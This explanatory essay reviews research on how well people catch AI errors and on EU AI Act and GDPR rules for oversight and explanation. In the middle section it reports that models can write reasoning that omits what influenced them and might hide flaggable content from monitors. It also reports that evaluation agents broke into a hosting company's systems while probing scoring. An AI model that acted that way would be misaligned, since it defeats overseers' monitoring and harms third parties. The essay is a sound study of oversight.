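Most reviewers have to judge one answer at a time rather than a whole model. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative, and to answer questions from a law school admission test. On the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that had most influenced the answer. Each group had about 100 people.

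On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. To reach 89%, they must have corrected at least 31% of the AI's errors. Adding highlighted words made no real difference (88%). The highlights made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so the gains on its correct answers and the losses on its errors roughly cancelled out. Highlights chosen by one of the researchers did no better than those chosen by a program, so the poor quality of the computed explanations was probably not the main problem.

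This kind of explanation presents only the case for the AI's answer. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and the AI wrongly calls it positive, the explanation highlights the praise and the reader may never reach the complaint. Bansal and his colleagues added highlights supporting the opposite answer when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

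The models in that study are old, but much stronger ones have produced a similar pattern. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. They took the most common answer among three people. In one form of help, Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers, with a short rationale for each. In another, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about.

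On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the suggested answers. On questions that Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the smaller questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the suggested answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the drop of over a third in reviewers' accuracy on the questions the models got wrong.

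Some of this loss was on dangerous cases. People recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans unaided, but 81.2% with the suggested answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions. Shi and colleagues caution that these are observational comparisons, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. On two of the eight sets of questions, the models could search the web when they worked alone but not when they assisted people, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

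Offering people several answers didn't reliably stop them from settling on a wrong one. On questions about deception, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another of its suggestions was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. The order was random and the model's confidence was hidden, so they weren't simply following a ranking. They may have picked the wrong answer because it came with a better argument.

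### Deciding first, or seeing only the evidence

A different approach is to delay the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate. They analysed results from 199 participants. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. The researchers call these designs cognitive forcing.

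The first column below is not in their results. It is an estimate based on the other two columns and the fact that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

| Share who chose the right ingredient | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | about 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | about 67% | 27% | 57% |

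Showing people the AI's suggestion immediately nearly eliminated their ability to catch its errors, and forcing restored less than half of what they had lost. With forcing, people also seem to have used the AI's correct suggestions slightly less. A hospital that cares mostly about the AI's errors should still use forcing, but it may not be worthwhile for an office sorting routine mail. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that making people decide first works better than making them wait.

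Forcing had other drawbacks. People found these designs more complex than seeing the AI's suggestion immediately. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their rate of fully correct choices, including the best replacement, from 2% to 11%. Everyone else's rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. People who trusted a design more also tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its review screen by staff preference could end up with the worst one for catching errors.

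The reviewer's screen can also leave out the AI's verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked sentences written by Google's Gemini against the web. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and the average person on 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the researchers varied which parts of its work people saw.

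Search results and quotations alone raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, no worse than their 61.5% unaided. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 85% where it was right, but where it was wrong, people did significantly worse than they did unaided. Quotations let readers check a claim for themselves instead of simply agreeing with a verdict.

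The evidence no longer helped measurably when Jain and colleagues repeated the test with raters who had more practice. Showing everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, now lowered accuracy.

The fact-checker's confidence was more useful for deciding which sentences people should see. Accepting its verdict where it was confident and sending the other 280 sentences to people raised accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when people also had the evidence. However, the figures imply that the fact-checker made about 236 errors, and that about 125 of them were in sentences no person saw, so *q* was zero for those errors by design.

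Giving people the case for and against several answers may work better than recommending one. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting illegal online content had to choose the law it broke. When the AI was wrong, people with this "evaluative" help chose correctly 28 percentage points more often than people with conventional explanations. This large effect is hard to reconcile with two other results. Shi's suggested answers did not protect people, and a version of Jain's experiment that showed arguments on both sides brought no improvement. The case *against* each answer may produce the benefit, though nobody has tested its effect separately.

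### Reading a model's reasoning

A language model's chain of thought looks like a better explanation than a heatmap because anyone can read it. On a hard problem, the model may also need that text to reach the answer, just as a person multiplying 47 by 36 on paper needs to write down 282 and 1,410 to get the total. When it does, a reader who finds a wrong step has probably found the cause of the error.

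On an easier question, the model may not need to write out its reasoning to find the answer. It can reach an answer for one reason and write down another, because training that rewards only correct answers doesn't require the written reasoning to mention everything that influenced them. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Models can also learn to give false reasons, as some did in the Pando experiment.

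Reading a model's reasoning can reveal a fault, but finding nothing wrong is weak evidence that there is no fault. Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and institutes take roughly this position in their 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They regard reading the chain of thought as a valuable but imperfect safety check. They also consider it fragile, because more training on outcomes alone could make the text harder to understand, training the text to look good could make it less honest, and future models might reason in activations instead of words. They want developers to measure how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, and to consider the result when deciding how to train and release a model.

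The warning about fragility was reasonable. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. An inspector who learned to read an earlier model's reasoning therefore can't assume that the skill works as well on its successor. A model might also learn to leave out of its reasoning anything that a monitor would flag.

It also matters why a person reads the reasoning. OpenAI's engineers read GPT-5.2's reasoning to find out how it had solved a programming problem. Someone who reads a model's reasoning to decide whether an answer is correct is closer to Jain's raters, who were worse at catching errors when they saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict. It's safer to use the reasoning to find claims that can be checked elsewhere than to judge whether it sounds convincing.

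There can also be too much for one person to read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending a minute on each would need nearly 1,200 hours, or about 29 working weeks. METR published its report on the agents' records in August, about six weeks after the incident. Reviewers of records this large have to divide the reading among many people, read a sample, or leave most of it to a program.

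After what it called a brief investigation, METR said that the attack seemed to be driven mainly by an interest in how the evaluation's scoring worked rather than by a wish to steal the answers. Readers can count the messages, but they have to infer the motive from what the agents wrote, which is less certain if the agents left out some of their reasons. If a program chooses which messages people see, it might also miss one that would change the conclusion.

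### AI critics

Besides choosing what people read, a program can point out faults for them to confirm. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise code that other models had written. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. For naturally occurring errors, graders preferred the critics' comments to the contractors' in 63% of cases. But the critics also reported bugs that did not exist.

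Contractors who worked with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so the combination did better than either alone. But the contractors seem to have helped mainly by removing false alarms, not by finding bugs the critic had missed. This result gives little support for keeping human reviewers to catch what an AI critic overlooks.

In a more recent experiment, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants checked whether court filings written by people met a list of legal requirements. An AI assistant that cited the filings raised their average accuracy by 6.0% and cut the time for each requirement by over 25%. Precision, the share of positive findings that were correct, generally rose, and there was no evidence that recall, the share of true cases that people found, fell. The citations may have helped for the same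 reason as the quotations in Jain's experiment. The result doesn't show that people would catch errors in an AI's own work, or errors the assistant missed.

### Who checks the reviewer?

If a person relies on an AI critic to check a model, a sceptic can object that the person now has to trust the critic instead. The same objection applies if a third program checks the critic.

People can check an AI reviewer's verdicts, with mixed results. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors among the verdicts of an AI judge that rates teaching videos, then had experts examine them. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct verdicts. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two.

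These experts were 4.4 times as likely to object to a wrong verdict as to a right one. At that ratio, replacing the judge's verdict whenever they objected would raise accuracy only if the judge was right less than about 81% of the time. This limit assumes their replacements were always correct, so in practice it would be lower.

An organisation can use planted faults to measure an AI reviewer's errors much more precisely than a person's. Suppose the true detection rate is 50%. An organisation might slip about 40 planted faults into a person's queue over several weeks, which would give a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. A program can review 4,000 in a night without tiring, which cuts the margin to about 1.5 points.

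Data from ordinary use are much less complete. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system in which AI critics check other models' work before the user sees it. In 41 of 522 sessions (7.9%), an error got past all the critics and reached the user. According to the paper, false alarms can't be counted directly, because nobody knows whether the work the critics rejected was correct. The 7.9% can include only errors that someone eventually noticed. Testing the critics on a mix of planted faults and sound work would measure both missed errors and false alarms.

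The organisation also has to measure the person and the AI reviewer together. If the original test misses a share *m* of faults, the AI reviewer catches a share *c* of those, and the person catches a share *q* of what remains, then the share that gets past all three is

*m*(1 − *c*)(1 − *q*).

Suppose *m* is 10% and a person working without an AI reviewer would catch 30% of the missed faults, so 7% of all faults get through. The company then adds an AI reviewer, and the person becomes less careful and catches only 10% of the faults it misses. If the AI reviewer catches 60% of the missed faults, only 3.6% of all faults get through, so adding it was worthwhile. If it catches only 15%, about 7.7% get through, and the company would have been safer without it. The AI reviewer has to catch more than about 22% to make up for the person's reduced care.

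An AI reviewer should also have different blind spots from the model it checks. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, and about 0.41 between the errors of people and either model. Always choosing the right answer when either source had it would have scored 74.9% with the two models, and 78% to 79% with one model and people. A second model from another company therefore gives some protection, but on these questions people added more information, even though they were no more accurate than the models.

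Testing with planted faults still requires some trust. Somebody has to decide which cases contain a fault, and experts can get this wrong, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. But people can check a few hundred planted cases slowly and argue about the doubtful ones, which is impossible for a million live outputs. They will also have to add new cases when the company changes its model, because the new model may make mistakes that the AI reviewer has never encountered.

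## What the law asks of operators and gives end users

An organisation can decide how carefully to test its reviewers, but EU law may require it to have them. The AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems in high-risk uses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals rights when a computer makes an important decision about them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that prevents someone from getting a loan as a high-risk use, so a bank's loan model illustrates how both laws work.

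The Act splits most duties between the provider, which offers a system under its own name, and the operator, which the Act calls the "deployer". If a bank buys its loan model from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the operator. A bank that puts its own brand on the model can take on the provider's duties too.

### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the main rule on oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it must enable the people the bank chooses to:

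- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The list covers both understanding and control, which Gaube and colleagues say an overseer needs. Control alone is not enough, because a better stop button won't help a loan officer who can't tell which refusals are wrong.

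The second item mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a law. But it only requires the provider to enable people to stay aware of the bias, and awareness may not prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses how hard this requirement is to enforce. A regulator can check that the manual contains a warning, but can't easily check whether an officer still remembers it on her fortieth file of the day. The article also argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The software company doesn't decide how many files the bank gives each officer, or whether the bank rewards speed.

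A regulator could instead have the bank plant wrong recommendations, to see whether the warning made its officers catch more.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a list. An operator may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each accepts 40% of false matches, 16% get past both, or more if the same lookalikes tend to fool both people. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in those areas can lead to an arrest.

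### How the provider and the operator divide the work

An overseer depends heavily on what the provider discloses. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for use must state the accuracy the provider measured, how it measured it, and any known circumstances that could change it. When appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for specific groups and describe the data behind it. The bank must therefore receive more than a pass result, but the article doesn't require the provider to hand over the cases the system failed. A manager who wanted to compare approval rates for home loans and car loans might have to run that test herself.

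The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what the operator then has to do.

| Matter | Provider | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Explains the system's limits and how to interpret its output | Follows the instructions |
| Oversight | Builds in controls, or identifies measures for the operator to take | Assigns people with the competence, training, authority and support to do the job |
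| Input data | Specifies the data the system needs, when appropriate | Keeps the data relevant and representative, if it controls them |
| Problems in use | Receives the operator's reports | Monitors the system, reports risks and serious incidents, and suspends use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk |
| Records | Describes how to collect and interpret the logs, where relevant | Keeps the logs it controls, normally for at least six months |

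The duty to suspend a system begins when the operator has reason to suspect a problem, so an operator with weak reviewers will have fewer reasons to suspend it. The system's logs help only someone who complains while the operator still has them. If an employer deletes its hiring system's logs after six months, nobody may be able to reconstruct what happened to a rejected applicant who complains in the seventh month.

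A bank that follows the internal governance rules in financial services law automatically fulfils Article 26's duty to monitor the system, but it still has to appoint competent overseers.

None of the three articles sets a minimum share of faults that an overseer must catch. A bank could train its officers, warn them about automation bias and let them override the model, yet never measure their conditional detection rate *q*. It is debatable whether people could "effectively" oversee such a system, as Article 14 requires. A regulator could reasonably interpret "effectively" as requiring evidence, but the article does not explicitly require any.

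### Which duties apply now

As of October 2026, the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not yet apply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the delay did not change the obligations themselves.

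Some other duties already apply. Since February 2025, providers and operators have had a duty concerning their staff's AI literacy. The original Act required them to ensure it, but the Omnibus weakened the duty, so they must now take measures to support it.

The Omnibus also gives companies a reason to introduce systems early. A private bank that starts using a loan model in November 2027 will stay outside the high-risk rules unless it significantly changes the model's design. If it starts in January 2028, the rules will apply. The exemption also gives the bank a reason to keep an old design, even when a redesign would make the model easier to oversee. Providers and operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

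In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes them as not strictly binding but likely to influence regulators. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes their statement that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". A bank therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by having an officer sign each refusal. This partly answers Green's concern that a nominal human check makes a doubtful system look acceptable.

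Guidance on oversight is a separate project. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a list from the Cypriot organisation EOC, shows that the Commission planned guidelines for 2026 on the high-risk requirements and operators' duties. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. It refers to the 2024 version of the Act and, as national guidance, doesn't bind regulators in other countries.

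### The customer who could not get a €10 contract

A refused applicant in 2026 can use the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, without waiting for the AI Act. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

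In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to use the word "solely" as a loophole by adding a person who clicks "approve". In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" requires. The case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she couldn't afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the check, and the firm went to court, claiming this would reveal trade secrets. It lost, because it had neither given her enough information nor properly justified withholding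 it. When she tried to enforce that ruling, the Vienna city authorities decided that the firm had already told her enough, although it had told her nothing more. She appealed, and an administrative court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what information the firm had to give her.

The Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. She needed to know which of her data the firm had used, and how, in order to contest the decision. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

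The small bank model from the verification example shows why this is more useful than a formula. In effect, it approves applicants if twice their income minus their debts is at least $40,000. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and debts of $30,000 falls $10,000 short, so the bank refuses her. Instead of sending her the formula, the bank could tell her that it would have approved her with an income of $35,000, or with debts of $20,000. If she paid off $10,000 last month and the bank's file doesn't show it, she will see at once that the refusal was wrong.

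The court's approach is consistent with the apartment experiments, in which seeing a model's coefficients did not make people better at correcting its mistakes. It also avoids some of the difficulty of explaining large models. According to the Commission's page, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, but a bank can find out how a change in the input would affect the answer by running the model again, without reading its parameters.

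The bank still has some choice about what to mention. Suppose a larger model also uses postcodes, and the applicant would have been approved if she lived two streets away. The bank's letter about income and debt could be true but omit the fact that would interest her most. The court requires the bank to explain the principles it actually applied, so the omission might break the law, but she would have trouble noticing it.

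A useful explanation can also reveal part of a trade secret. Both alternatives in the example letter lie on the line where twice the income minus the debt equals $40,000. A competitor who knew that the rule was a straight line could use that one letter to work out where the bank draws it. Real credit scores use more factors, which makes this harder. If a company believes that an explanation would expose a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Countries are not allowed to make a rule that trade secrets always take priority.

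### What Article 86 adds

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the AI Act's own right to an explanation. It applies when an operator makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator must then clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

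AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that Article 86 of the AI Act may have limited practical effect, partly because it overlaps with the GDPR. This is probably right for fully automated decisions. Article 86 could matter more when a loan officer has genuinely weighed the model's score against other evidence, because it covers that case and the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions may not.

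The explanation might still lack detail. A bank could write that the model's score counted heavily and that the main elements were income and debt, without telling the applicant what would have changed the result. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, says the information must allow people to challenge a decision effectively.

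It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus did not postpone it, and most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify those systems do not apply until December 2027. A bank could therefore answer a request today by saying that it has no high-risk system in the legal sense. The exemption for older systems supports the bank's position, because on its face it exempts operators of unchanged systems from nearly the whole Act, apart from the bans. A refused applicant would be wise to rely on the GDPR for now.

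The wider package of EU digital reforms could also change the GDPR. Its proposed amendments were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### A loan applicant, a chatbot user and someone with the weights

These rights help people in some positions much more than others.

| | Refused loan applicant | Chatbot user | Person running an open-weight model |
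|---|---|---|---|
| Can see | The decision, their own data and an explanation on request | Every answer they receive | Outputs, parameters and activations |
| Can test | Whether the data are correct | Any question they choose, within the service's limits | Anything, as often as their computer allows |
| Can contest | The decision, before the company, the data protection authority or a court | Usually little, since nobody has made a decision about them | Nothing, unless someone else has made a decision about them |

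Although the loan applicant has the strongest rights, she is the least able to test the model. She can't submit a hundred invented applications to see what happens, but she can compare the explanation with what she knows about her own circumstances.

A chatbot user can ask the same question in different ways and check the answers elsewhere. The law mainly entitles this user to know that they are interacting with AI. *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, from the European Commission, states that providers must make sure people know this, and the duty has applied since August 2026. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) points out that a label shows how content was made, not whether it is true or what to do if it is wrong. If the chatbot gives someone the wrong tax deadline, Article 86 doesn't help, because the answer isn't an operator's decision about them.

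Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it at will, which Shen considers enough for trust. They can change one word of a prompt and collect 30 new answers, or try tools that read activations. But nobody owes them an explanation, so they have to find the faults alone. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the provision that exempts people from operators' duties when their use is purely personal. Systems under free and open-source licences are also largely outside the Act, unless they are high-risk, fall under its bans or have transparency duties.

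Organisations may be able to detect the unequal approval rates that no single applicant can see. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* explains that any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the authority that supervises the market. A consumer group could collect refusal letters from many applicants and look for a pattern. The Omnibus also lets public bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law request documents about a system through that authority when their work requires it. Such a body could ask for each group's approval rate.

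### Whether people can use these rights

Professional reviewers often miss errors, and members of the public usually have less training and less information. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues tested 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read descriptions of medical problems, then tried to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use at home.

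When the chatbots worked alone from the full descriptions, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without one. Some participants left out important symptoms when they asked for help, and some didn't take up a correct suggestion. An automated test of the chatbots alone would have missed this failure, and neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted it. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions, but the models' medical knowledge can't explain a gap this large.

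Detecting a false answer is a narrower task. In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people used a language model's responses to answer factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on the model, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This is a reason to prefer explanations that people can check against something else, as the applicant can check the bank's figure for her debts.

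Fewer experiments come close to testing the legal right to contest a decision. For *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people a loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to appeal. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a way to appeal made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected these judgments. They measured what people thought of the process but didn't test whether people could tell a wrong refusal from a right one. An explanation that improves people's opinion of a bank could discourage them from appealing.

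A right to contest corrects a wrong decision only if the person notices the error, appeals and wins. The share of wrong decisions that it corrects is therefore

(share noticed) × (share of those appealed) × (share of appeals that succeed).

In an invented example, 40% of wrongly refused applicants notice the mistake, a quarter of those appeal, and half of the appeals succeed. The bank then corrects 5% of its wrong refusals. If clearer explanations doubled the share who noticed and the other two shares stayed the same, the bank would correct 10%. Researchers could measure how many applicants notice mistakes by giving volunteers realistic refusals, some based on false data about them, and recording which ones they challenge.

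### Someone to answer, or a capacity nobody has shown

These laws can be read as making someone answerable. The bank must put a named person in charge of the model, keep its records and stop using it when something looks wrong. If it breaks Article 26, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The phone customer in Austria could win her case without technical skill because the company had to answer her and a court could make it do so. On this reading, the law can be useful even if overseers miss most faults, because it gives regulators and courts somewhere to start.

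On the second, less favorable reading, Article 14 relies on the overseer to notice unexpected performance, interpret outputs correctly and watch for her own tendency to defer to the system. The GDPR relies on an ordinary person to contest a decision with the help of a short explanation. Neither law establishes that people can do these things well enough to prevent much harm. A loan officer could meet every formal requirement, miss a fault that few people would have caught, and be blamed for it.

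The evidence supports the first reading for individual errors of fact. A customer who objects that her file is out of date gives the human reviewer a specific claim to check, which is much easier than searching a thousand ordinary refusals for an unknown fault. The second reading is more convincing for faults that can't be seen in a single case, because neither the applicant nor the officer handling her file has the figures that would reveal them. Regulators could reduce that problem by asking operators for measured detection rates as well as training certificates.
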